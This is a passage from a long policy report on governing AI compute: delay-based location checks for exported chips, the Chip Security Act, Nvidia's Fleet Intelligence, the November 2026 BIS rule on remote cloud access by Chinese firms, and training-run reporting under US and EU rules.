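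Real signals are slower than the formula allows because light in optical fiber moves at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum and cables rarely run straight. A millisecond of round trip covers at most 100 km of cable. A chip in Bangkok, 1,400 km from Singapore, would need at least 14 milliseconds to reply, and probably much more. The reply must arrive within 17 milliseconds to rule out Shenzhen, which leaves little margin, so Thailand would probably need its own landmark. Vietnam would be even harder because Hanoi is roughly 150 km from the Chinese border, and a server there would have to reply within about a millisecond to rule out China.

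A worldwide system would need "several dozen" landmarks, according to a study by Brass and Aarne that Ansari summarizes. Several landmarks can check the same chip. Each reply time puts the chip inside a circle around that landmark, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

### Tests so far

Developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia H100s, according to *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a related test on rented cloud GPUs, in which the measured times were consistent with the GPU's true site and ruled out nine of 11 false data center locations around the world. The test used messages that network equipment treats as low priority, which slowed the replies and made the circles larger than necessary.

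One of the 169 measuring points that responded reported a time that was impossibly short for its registered location, probably because its operator had registered the wrong place. The researchers discarded the reading because it conflicted with the rest. A verification system would have to be sure of its own servers' locations before it could work out where a chip is.

Even a well-built system gives an area instead of an address. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for adding secure processors to AI chips, expects only country-level precision. That is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but it would often be too coarse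 to tell Singapore from the Malaysian state of Johor, across a narrow strait, and it could never show which of two nearby warehouses holds a server.

### Keys, networks and chips that are switched off

The signature identifies a chip only as long as the key stays inside it. Ansari writes that H100s already have a protected area that could do the signing. The proposal for secure processors needs only a device that can reliably prove its identity, but its designers think stronger physical protection for the key would make the result much more trustworthy than with today's chips. Scher and Thiergart write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that designing new chips with better security would add at least two years.

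Network delays also matter because whoever runs the check has to set the time limit above the slowest reply an honest chip might give, and each extra millisecond allows for about 100 km more cable. *5G CATS* (2026), which examines location checks over mobile networks, gives a range of about 27 to 57 milliseconds for honest replies on ordinary 5G. At 27 milliseconds the formula allows 4,000 km, so even the fastest of those replies to a Singapore server could not rule out that the chip was in Shenzhen. A special low-delay 5G service reduced the variation to 2.6 milliseconds in simulation. Data centers normally have fiber connections, whose delays vary less, but the limit still has to allow for occasional slow periods.

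A chip that is switched off can't reply to a location check. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates delay-based checks as highly effective and much less intrusive than site visits, but notes that they reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. The Super Micro servers allegedly left for China at one of those stages, and Megaspeed's missing chips may still be in storage.

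The check would still have helped with the Super Micro servers, because thousands of them would never have replied and officials could have asked why within weeks. A rule would need to set a deadline for each chip's first reply, or an owner could claim indefinitely that its servers were not installed yet. After the deadline, the owner would have to show the chip to someone. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a similar arrangement, with delay checks running all the time and video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong.

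### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, the main bill on the subject, in May 2025, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The House version from the same month, reproduced in AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), would require within 180 days that every advanced AI chip have a location verification mechanism before export. License holders would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user, or showed signs of tampering.

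The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

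The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously that same month, Avellar and Grunewald report. In June, Representative Bill Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed adding a longer and looser version to the annual defense authorization bill:

| | Bill as introduced, May 2025 | Defense bill amendment, June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requirement takes effect | Within 180 days | Within one year, after a report to Congress and a draft rule |
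| What an exported chip needs | A mechanism that verifies its location | Any of several mechanisms that can show illegal diversion |
| Reports of diversion or tampering | License holders must make them | The final rule may require reports of failed checks |
| Ways to alter the functions of chips acquired illegally | Commerce must study them | No specific instruction to study them |
| Waiver | None | Commerce may waive any requirement, with 30 days' notice to Congress |

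Under the amendment, Commerce could accept periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site, delay-based checks, or other methods that it finds convincing. It could also let an American company, its subsidiary, or another firm that it considers reliable attest that all chips are accounted for. The American company would have to certify that it continuously controls, operates, repairs and disposes of the chips. An American cloud provider with a data center in Johor could vouch for its own chips this way. Commerce could also set different requirements for different regions and companies.

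This flexibility makes the rule easier to comply with and its effect harder to predict. At the December 3 Senate hearing, Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, said that any exported chip should be "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". Commerce could comply with the June text without tagging any chips, by relying on audits and company statements. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" audits could be announced in advance, giving owners time to prepare. Rehman admits to having no legal training, but the wording does allow announced audits, and the Super Micro indictment describes that kind of preparation.

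Rehman also complains about the deadlines. If the June text became law at the end of December 2026, Commerce would owe Congress a report by late July 2027, a draft rule by late September and a final rule by the end of December. Commerce could move faster.

The bill is now close to passing. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed it and other chip measures for the first time on December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval that congressional leaders needed to add it to the defense bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has passed a defense authorization bill every year for more than half a century. The final text was due within days and could still differ from the June amendment. Faisal describes a requirement for location tracking or inventory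 monitoring, which suggests that the bill still allows a choice of methods.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has software that does part of this. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as an opt-in tool for running data centers, which customers would install themselves to track power use, hot spots, errors and how busy each GPU was. The product, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available by May 2026. A small program on the customer's server streams this data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The program is open source, so customers can read its code. A separate Nvidia service uses cryptography to verify the GPU's integrity.

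Nvidia did not originally promote its tool as a way to locate chips. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) cites an MIT Technology Review report that the tool's data could indicate which country a chip is in. According to that report, Nvidia had confirmed this to Reuters but would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool uses server data and communication delays to judge whether a chip is at its authorized site.

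On November 30, 2026, three days before Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies, such as Megaspeed, that mainly rent out AI chips. Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia gave no start date. Nvidia describes the software as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. The data therefore goes to Nvidia first, and BIS would see it when it audits a customer, which is slower than getting an alert when a chip stops replying.

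Most other customers can still decline to install the software. Even a neocloud that has to run it could switch it off, because the neocloud controls the servers. Nvidia would presumably notice that the reports had stopped, but its power to respond is mostly commercial. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud providers in the region must join a monitoring program to qualify as official partners. Losing that status would hurt a company that wants to keep buying from Nvidia, but it would matter less to one that can buy elsewhere, as Megaspeed apparently did.

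Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs and that the number is growing. That is fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone imported. Even if all the covered GPUs were Blackwells, at about 2.5 H100e each, they would be about half a percent of the world's AI compute.

Having Nvidia run the check also creates a conflict of interest, because the company would be reporting on customers whose orders it wants. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* recommends that a third party certified by BIS operate the servers, and that a single body be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after it changes hands several times. The second recommendation would address a weakness in Nvidia's current arrangement. Nvidia sells mostly through other companies, and a location reading is of little use to someone who doesn't know who bought the chip or where it belongs.

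### Backdoors and kill switches

In July 2025, two months after the bill was introduced, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained "backdoors", hidden ways for an outsider to get in. The regulator pointed to calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A few days later, its chief security officer wrote that backdoors or kill switches, which let someone disable a chip remotely, would give hackers a permanent weakness to exploit.

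The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that supports the bill, replies that software for delay-based checks would confirm a chip's approximate region but could not show anyone which models the chip trains or what data it processes. The center adds that companies like Nvidia already collect far more intrusive data on their customers' chips.

That is a good answer for a bare location check, which only requires the chip to sign a random number. One version of the secure-processor proposal reveals even less. The device measures its own distance from a landmark without identifying itself, then reports only that it is in a permitted area. The answer is weaker for Fleet Intelligence, which also sends Nvidia details of how customers use their chips. A foreign government that accepted a bare location check might reasonably refuse Fleet Intelligence.

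The suspicion about kill switches also had some basis in the 2025 bill, which told Commerce to study ways to modify the functions of illegally acquired chips. The June 2026 amendment dropped that instruction. It also says that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence (which stops a chip from working outside a set area), physical changes to hardware, or anything that would meaningfully weaken a chip's cybersecurity.

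The clause states only that the section does not order Commerce to require kill switches, though supporters sometimes describe it as a ban on them. A neighboring clause preserves whatever powers Commerce has under other laws, so a buyer in Riyadh or Jakarta would be relying on future administrations not to use those powers.

Some engineers want checks that can stop a chip from working. *5G CATS* proposes giving each chip a short-lived permission to compute, which it renews by passing a check. The paper rejects a harsher design that erases the chip's key after a single failure, because it would have disabled chips whose reported location was true. Its statistical test uses a chip's pattern of missed checks to tell a poor connection from a false location. An error does little harm if a missed check only leads to a phone call, but if it shuts down a data center in the middle of a training run,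 the owner has good reason to fear both mistakes by the system's operator and a hacker who gets control of it.

Code that answers outside messages can also have flaws, even if it only reports location. The amendment directs Commerce to examine the risk of new vulnerabilities each year when it considers stronger mechanisms. It also calls for flexible arrangements in countries whose laws restrict sending data abroad.

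### Cost and lost sales

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. In September 2026, CSET called the cost "feasible but non-trivial". Part of the difference may be that CSET's system includes physical inspections to follow up on suspicious readings.

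Those inspections could easily cost more than the servers. If the system covered a million exported chips and 1% of them failed to reply in a given month for innocent reasons, BIS would have 10,000 chips to ask about. It has been doing somewhat more than a thousand end-use checks a year. Chips at one site share a network, so most of the failures would come in groups that one call to the operator could explain, but someone would still have to make the calls and judge the answers. The administration has asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in fiscal 2027, more than twice its 2024 budget. Avellar and Grunewald expect a shortage of resources even then.

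Sellers also worry about delay. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a hub in Malaysia, said the new license requirement added "an entirely new layer of compliance" for honest customers who had already passed screening. He was happy to install Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval.

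Both versions of the bill move toward the same trade by asking Commerce to recommend looser export rules for chips that include the security mechanisms. Looser rules are probably the best answer to the fear that buyers will turn to Chinese suppliers, because a government that distrusts American tracking might still accept it in exchange for more chips and shorter waits. The June amendment would also let Commerce waive the requirements if they burden American competitiveness and are pointless because enough foreign chips are available.

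### Chips already sold, other makers, and tenants

The amendment would apply to chips when someone exports them, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country. A chip that is already abroad and stays with its owner would be exempt. By Epoch AI's estimates, about 18% of the world's AI compute is outside the United States and China. If that share applies to a stock of 50 million H100e, about 9 million were already there before the bill passed. Exports could continue for another year before the final rule.

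Owners could add the software to many of these chips, since H100s have the necessary hardware and Fleet Intelligence already runs on deployed GPUs. Owners with nothing to hide might agree to install it, but people who hold smuggled chips in China have no reason to.

Scher and Thiergart consider attaching a separate secure processor to existing chips, which might take one to two years to develop and another year to manufacture and install. A government would first have to find the chips through owners' reports, intelligence work or whistleblowers, so this method can't produce the initial list of locations. It could help keep that list current.

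Remote checking also covers only chips whose makers cooperate or are subject to American law. The bill includes AMD's and Nvidia's data center chips in the controlled categories, but Fleet Intelligence monitors only Nvidia hardware. Neither would cover Huawei's processors or other Chinese companies' AI chips.

Verifying a chip's location doesn't show who is using it or what it is computing. For example, chips that Chinese companies rent abroad could pass every location check.

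## Cloud customers: who rents the chips

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies were renting roughly one million H100 equivalents (H100e) abroad at the end of 2025, more than twice what smugglers had brought into China. Renting lets a company use chips that it could not lawfully buy. The January 2026 rule that opened the way for H200 sales to China limited case-by-case license review to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 (BIS 2026). An H100 or H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a B200 about 40,000, so a Chinese company that wanted B200s generally had to smuggle or rent them.

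Renting was legal because BIS did not consider it an export. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm alert, traces this to an advisory opinion of January 2009, in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity over a network is not subject to the export rules. BIS reaffirmed that position in 2014. A data center in Johor could therefore sell hours on its chips to a company in Shenzhen, even though shipping the chips there would have required a license.

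Journalists have documented a few of these arrangements, including Alibaba's contract with Megaspeed. In November 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that a Shanghai startup called INF Tech had arranged to use about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta. Indosat, an Indonesian telecom company, had bought them from Aivres, the American company that was also Megaspeed's main supplier. Those chips come to about 5,800 H100e, or 0.6% of ChinaTalk's estimate of what Chinese companies were renting. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), its chair, John Moolenaar, said that China had exploited such loopholes "for years", but he named no companies. The public record is good evidence that Chinese firms rent chips abroad, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many.

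### Borrowing an idea from banks

Banks have to find out who their customers are, watch for suspicious activity and report it to the government. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed a similar duty for companies that rent out large amounts of AI computing power. At the time, US cloud providers did not have to verify customers' identities before giving them access to advanced chips.

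Under the proposal, the provider would collect the customer's incorporation papers and the names of its directors and beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it). It would check these against government registries and sanctions lists, and ask what the computing power was for. It would then report customers who met the government's definition of high risk. Warning signs might include an unclear source of funds, large flows of data to a country of concern, or a request for much more compute than today's leading models need.

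The duty would start at a certain total number of FLOP, which Egan and Heim suggested setting at about the level of GPT-4's training run. Providers already have the information to apply such a threshold because they bill by the chip-hour:

FLOP = chip-hours × 3,600 × the chip's rated speed × the share of that speed achieved

The 10^26 run would be billed as about 70 million H100-hours. The provider can't know what share of the chips' rated speed the customer achieved without looking at the customer's work, but it can assume a value or count every chip-hour at full speed. Egan and Heim propose warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, so that the checks are complete before a customer reaches it. They expect few customers to be near the threshold, since frontier developers use far more compute than everyone else.

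They argued against banning Chinese companies from the cloud. A chip that has reached China can't be recalled, but a provider can end a rental at any time and always knows how much the customer is using. A ban would also take business from American companies and push Chinese customers toward domestic chips or other suppliers. This is a good argument for allowing rentals if providers know who their customers are, but in 2023 providers often had no reason to find out.

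### The proposal of January 2024 and the bill in Congress

The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) would have made much of this a legal requirement for US cloud providers. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, a provider would have had to record its name, address, means of payment and internet addresses, and identify anyone who had substantial control of it or owned at least 25% of it. If five people owned equal shares, each would hold only 20%, so the provider would have had to rely on the vaguer control test to identify whoever was in charge.

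A provider's foreign resellers would have had to run the same checks, because a barred customer could otherwise have rented from a reseller. A provider that knew a reseller had not fixed its failings would have had 30 days to end the relationship. Providers would also have had to tell Commerce each year how many foreign accounts they could not verify.

Providers would also have had to report some training runs. If a provider learned that a foreign customer's deal could lead to the training of a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity, it would have had 15 days to report the deal. The report would have given the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, the type of chip, and the measures protecting the model's weights. Commerce left the technical definition of these models to later guidance.

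Commerce had still not finalized the proposal in March 2025. By then President Trump had revoked one of the two executive orders it was based on, the 2023 Biden order that called for the training reports. The other, which Trump had signed in January 2021, was still a legal basis for the identity checks.

Members of Congress meanwhile tried to change the law that the 2009 opinion interpreted. The Remote Access Security Act would let Commerce control remote access to a chip much as it controls the chip's export. The House passed one version in 2024 and another in January 2026. But until November 2026, according to Wiley, US export controls still did not stop data centers from serving customers in places where the chips themselves would have needed a license.

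Some individual licenses did set conditions on renting. Morgan Lewis found that the administration was imposing, deal by deal, many of the KYC requirements that the AI Diffusion Rule would have made general. But these conditions bound only companies that needed a license, and a Singaporean company buying chips for a Malaysian data center did not need one.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS issued the rule that changed this, but the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to a BIS press release (2026). In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS staff now have to interpret and enforce a rule they did not write.

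BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, regulates the renting of computing power by controlling chip shipments instead of the rental service. Anyone who exports or re-exports an advanced chip, or transfers one within a foreign country, needs a license if they know it is going to a data center that will provide a significant volume of computing power to a company based in a listed country. The listed countries are Macau and those under a US arms embargo, including China. A company counts as based in a listed country if its ultimate parent is based in one.

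BIS writes that the rule covers data centers "wherever located", so a Japanese or Brazilian operator needs a license if its tenants are Chinese. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the rule too narrowly, as restricting sales to data centers in arms-embargoed nations.

A significant volume is more than 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The law firm says sites count together if they are linked, meaning they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator with several connected buildings can't stay under the limit by spreading a Chinese customer's work among them.

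The duty also continues after the sale. If a data center begins to serve Chinese companies above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a license for chips it already has. This applies even if the current holder was not a party to the original sale or the chips are built into a foreign-made server. Data centers that were already providing such services must get a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

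The license requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries comes from the same rule and depends only on destination. A local cloud company in Johor now needs a license whoever its tenants are, while the same company in Japan would need one only if a party to the sale knew about its Chinese tenants. Buyers with a US headquarters or parent are exempt from the destination requirement if the exporter files reports, but not, as BIS describes the rule, from the restriction on Chinese tenants. An American provider in Johor can therefore import chips without a license unless it wants to rent more than 12 million TPP of them to a company like Alibaba.

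Chips that stay in the United States appear to fall outside the rule. BIS describes it as covering exports and transfers to overseas data centers, and renting chips in Virginia to a Chinese company involves neither. The 2024 proposal, which has not been finalized, would at least have required the Virginia provider to identify its customer.

### How much computing power is 12 million TPP?

For an H100, taking its speed in trillions of 16-bit operations per second:

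990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

Newer chips reach the limit in smaller numbers:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to reach 12 million TPP | Servers, at eight chips each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 (2020) | 5,000 | 2,400 | 300 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 760 | 95 |
| B200 | 40,000 | 300 | 37 |

The 760 H100s would draw about a megawatt, including cooling. That is a tenth of the size at which BIS told exporters to take extra care, and smaller than the smallest sites that satellite analysts can reliably recognize. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells total roughly 92 million TPP, almost eight times the threshold.

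The limit of 760 H100s is far below frontier scale. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs 32,500 H100s, 43 times as many. Under the same assumptions, 760 H100s could complete about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. That is more than the strictest treaty proposals would allow for a single run, but few people would call the result a frontier model.

The rule limits how much compute a customer has at one time, while Egan and Heim wanted to limit the total it uses. A capacity limit is easier to apply because both sides know the number of chips when they sign the contract. But a company with just under 12 million TPP could complete nearly 10^25 FLOP a year without anyone needing a license, and reach GPT-4's total of about 2 × 10^25 in a little over two years. By then GPT-4 would be even further behind the frontier than it is today, so the capacity limit is probably the better choice for frontier training.

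BIS's explanation leaves unclear whose compute counts toward the limit. In some places it refers to "an entity" based in a listed country and in others to "companies". Ten unrelated Chinese startups with 100 H100s each would exceed the limit together but not separately. If the limit applies to all Chinese customers combined, a provider has to count every one of them, and a data center with only small tenants could need a license.

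### What a provider can know

A provider knows which company signed the contract and who pays. It also knows how many chips the customer rents, of what type and for how many hours, and how the chips are connected. A customer renting thousands of chips for months usually negotiates with a sales team, which has its own reasons to check that the customer can pay. Egan and Heim therefore expect providers to hear about such large orders well before the work starts.

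Ownership is harder to establish. US export law defines "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability, which officials can infer when someone has deliberately avoided the facts. A provider therefore takes a legal risk if it never asks about a customer's parent company, but it may have no knowledge in the legal sense if it asks and gets a convincing false answer. BIS expects data centers and chip exporters to do "robust due diligence", which means finding out whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls a customer, even through other companies.

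The rule's practical effect will depend on what BIS accepts as robust. A provider could ask for a shareholder list and file it, or it could trace each shareholder back to a person. The difference matters in cases like Megaspeed, whose ultimate owners are still unproven. A cloud provider's compliance department would have less time than the people who have investigated Megaspeed, and no power to demand documents from third parties.

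BIS suspended until November 9, 2026 a related rule on companies owned by blacklisted firms. The law firm Parker Poe (2026) found practical obstacles to complying with it. No commercial screening tool could add up the stakes held by owners on different blacklists, and European privacy law and China's law against foreign sanctions might bar companies from collecting the ownership data BIS wanted. Remote-access checks also involve establishing ownership, so providers with European or Chinese customers will probably face the same legal conflict.

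The hardest thing to learn about customers is what they are doing with the chips. Cloud companies market their services as private, and some offer confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while the chip works on it so that the provider can't read it. Egan and Heim suggest inferring the purpose from how the chips are networked and used, since training a large model keeps thousands of closely connected chips busy for weeks. But serving a popular model can take just as much hardware. Providers can easily ask customers to state their purpose, but the answer is difficult to verify.

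The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that online shops and social networks show their users, because BIS does not consider them a comparable security threat. The exemption depends on the customer's purpose. Alibaba runs some of the world's largest online shops, so it could honestly claim the exemption for part of what it rents. But it could also train a language model on the same chips when they were not ranking products, and a provider that had promised not to look at the customer's work might not find out.

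### Splitting a large order

Banks in the United States have to report cash transactions above $10,000 a day, so some customers began making several smaller ones. This is called structuring, and it is a crime. A company that wanted to avoid the compute limit could do something similar by renting 700 H100s from each of several providers, so that each provider would see only a legal order.

Splitting orders to stay under a limit is harder for a training run than for cash. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so developers want them in one cluster, and connected clusters in different places could count as linked data centers under the rule. A company would need more than 40 orders below the limit to get enough chips for the 10^26 run. Serving a finished model is much easier to divide, because each user's request can go to a different site. The rule is meant to prevent both, but it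 is likely to work better against training.

Providers could catch split orders by comparing customer lists, but Egan and Heim warn that US antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors. They suggest a cryptographic technique called private set intersection, which lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the others. It would identify only customers who gave both companies the same name or owner.

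### What banks have found

Banks' experience shows the risk of relying on businesses to check their customers. Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970, but for the first decade or so regulators did not enforce its reporting rules and few banks followed them. After the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985, reporting rose sharply across the industry, as did customers' attempts to avoid it.

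Nobody has a good figure for how often banks discover a hidden owner, because the owners who stay hidden are not in the data. The nearest evidence is an experiment that the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman published in 2012. They posed as consultants and asked more than 3,700 firms that set up companies for clients, in 182 countries, to form a company for them. About 48% of the replies did not ask for proper identification, and 22% did not ask for any identity documents. These firms were supposed to learn the owner's name at the start, and if they don't ask, a bank or cloud provider that checks the paperwork later has little to find.

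Egan and Heim hoped a new US register of beneficial owners would help. Companies had to start reporting to it in January 2024, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. A provider that wants to know who owns a customer formed in Delaware therefore mostly has to ask the customer.

Banks' customer checks are also expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions in the United States spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. The Treasury's financial crimes unit had a proposed 2024 budget of $229 million, somewhat more than BIS had for everything it controlled. Compute providers should need to spend much less, because a bank may have millions of customers, while only a small number of companies rent chips by the thousand. Egan and Heim suggest that a government team could even investigate many of those customers itself.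 They had a much higher threshold in mind, though, and expected only a handful of customers to check. At 760 H100s, the list would be a good deal longer.

### What the industry disputes

Industry lawyers object most to how the rule treats data centers that were already serving Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster says BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about them. BIS calls the new control a logical extension of existing ones because selling chips to Chinese-owned companies abroad already required a license, which Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, confirms. But that requirement applied to companies buying chips, and a data center that kept its chips and rented out time on them could cite BIS's own 2009 and 2014 opinions in its defense. This is probably why BIS threatens existing services with future export restrictions instead of penalties for past conduct.

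Morrison Foerster also expects companies to contest the threshold and how linked sites count toward it. Most large cloud companies connect their data centers so that work can move between them, which makes it hard to say where one linked group ends. The firm suggests that operators consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. Companies have until January 19, 2027, to comment on the rule, which is already in force. Existing services must have their licenses four weeks after that date.

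Egan and Heim raised the commercial objection in 2023 that American companies will lose customers to suppliers that ask fewer questions. BIS's case-by-case review of license applications could reduce that loss, since the agency could approve a Chinese retailer with a clear purpose and a cooperative provider while refusing a startup with unknown backers. But the agency could also take so long to decide that customers go elsewhere.

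### Host governments and providers beyond US reach

Egan and Heim advised Washington to approach other governments diplomatically first and hold the threat of withholding chips in reserve. In the November rule, BIS instead begins with threats. It says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, which could face consequences including import restrictions, tighter chip licensing and a lower status in the US export control system. Commerce can also add countries to the five that now need licenses.

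Singapore and Malaysia have the most at stake, since Chinese companies rent many of their chips in the region. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required permits to export American AI chips from its territory, but this doesn't help with rentals, because only data crosses the border. Singapore's prime minister has said his government is talking with American officials about Megaspeed. BIS would need the same kind of help to check a local provider's list of tenants, and the threats may make that help harder to get.

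The rule works by threatening a provider's access to future chips, so its effect depends on how much the provider needs them. A cloud company that plans to buy Nvidia's next generation has a strong reason to comply. One that already has all the chips it wants could keep serving Chinese tenants after February and accept that it won't receive any more. BIS would have to discover the violation, then either persuade the host government to act or put the company on the Entity List, which mainly restricts future supplies. Losing those supplies matters more over time, because chips age quickly and a provider without new ones loses customers who want to train competitive models.

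A provider that runs only Chinese-made chips needs no supplies from the United States. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had made chips equivalent to about 900,000 H100s by the end of 2025, and any buyer could rent them out abroad without filing paperwork with the US government. Egan and Heim worried that under a purely American scheme, the customers who value privacy most would move to providers outside it. Those most willing to move would include the companies that BIS most wants to identify.

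## Training runs: what developers must report

Customer checks can show who rents a large number of chips, but Google trains on its own chips in its own buildings and has no cloud provider to report it. Several governments have therefore imposed reporting duties on developers themselves. These rules differ in what triggers them and in how early the government learns of a training run. Only one, a US order that is no longer in force, required anyone to report where the hardware was.

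### The US order of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, or above 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Developers also had to disclose their cybersecurity and risk management practices, according to the summary of the order in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). The Commerce Department collected the reports, which had to cover both planned and current runs.

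A second duty applied to hardware. Owners of large clusters had to report their location and total computing power. Ansari gives the cutoff as 10^20 operations per second with networking above 100 gigabits per second. In H100s, using the speed for 16-bit numbers:

10^20 ÷ (9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 101,000 H100s

A cluster at the reporting cutoff, running at 40% of its rated speed, would finish a 10^26-operation training run in 29 days. A cluster of 32,500 H100s could finish the same run in 90 days but was far below the cutoff, so a developer might have had to report the run but not the cluster.

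The White House said in January 2024 that Commerce had begun requiring developers to submit reports, including safety test results. In September 2024 BIS proposed making the reports quarterly, but it had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the underlying executive order in January 2025. Commerce never published the reports or said how many it received.

There may not have been many completed runs to report under the order. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model estimated to have used more than 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, a month after the order ended. The government would have learned about runs of that size mostly from plans, and the reports stopped just as the first such models were appearing. Since then, American reporting duties have come mainly from the states.

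### The EU's duty to notify

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Under *Article 52*, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan large runs well in advance, so the Commission's guidelines expect them to estimate total compute before starting pre-training, the main run that builds a model's general abilities. The Commission could therefore hear about a run before it begins.

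The notification has to give the estimated FLOP to two significant figures and explain the method. A developer can calculate the figure from chip-hours, as a cloud provider would, or start from the model itself. For many language models, this formula is close enough:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Training a model with 300 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the threshold. The guidelines count every operation equally, whatever the number format.

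They also allow an error of 30%. A developer whose run really used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could honestly estimate 9.5 × 10^24 and not notify anyone. This matters little for the largest models, which are far above the threshold, but any official list could be wrong about models near it.

The European Commission's AI Office receives the notifications. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand information, ask for access to a model to test it, require safety measures, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. It can also have a model taken off the market. The Commission still says it prefers to start with informal technical talks with developers.

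The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of systemic-risk models got additional questions. More than 30 companies received requests, according to a Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), but the Commission did not publish the full list.

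It is unclear how many models developers have notified the Commission about. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The Commission does not appear to have published a list or a count by early December 2026. In September it would not say which model versions are available in the EU, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

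The closest public substitute for the Commission's count is Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of 33 models estimated at 10^25 FLOP or more. The Commission's count could be lower, because developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. It could also be higher, because developers may have notified the Commission of unreleased models and many new models have come out since the list was made.

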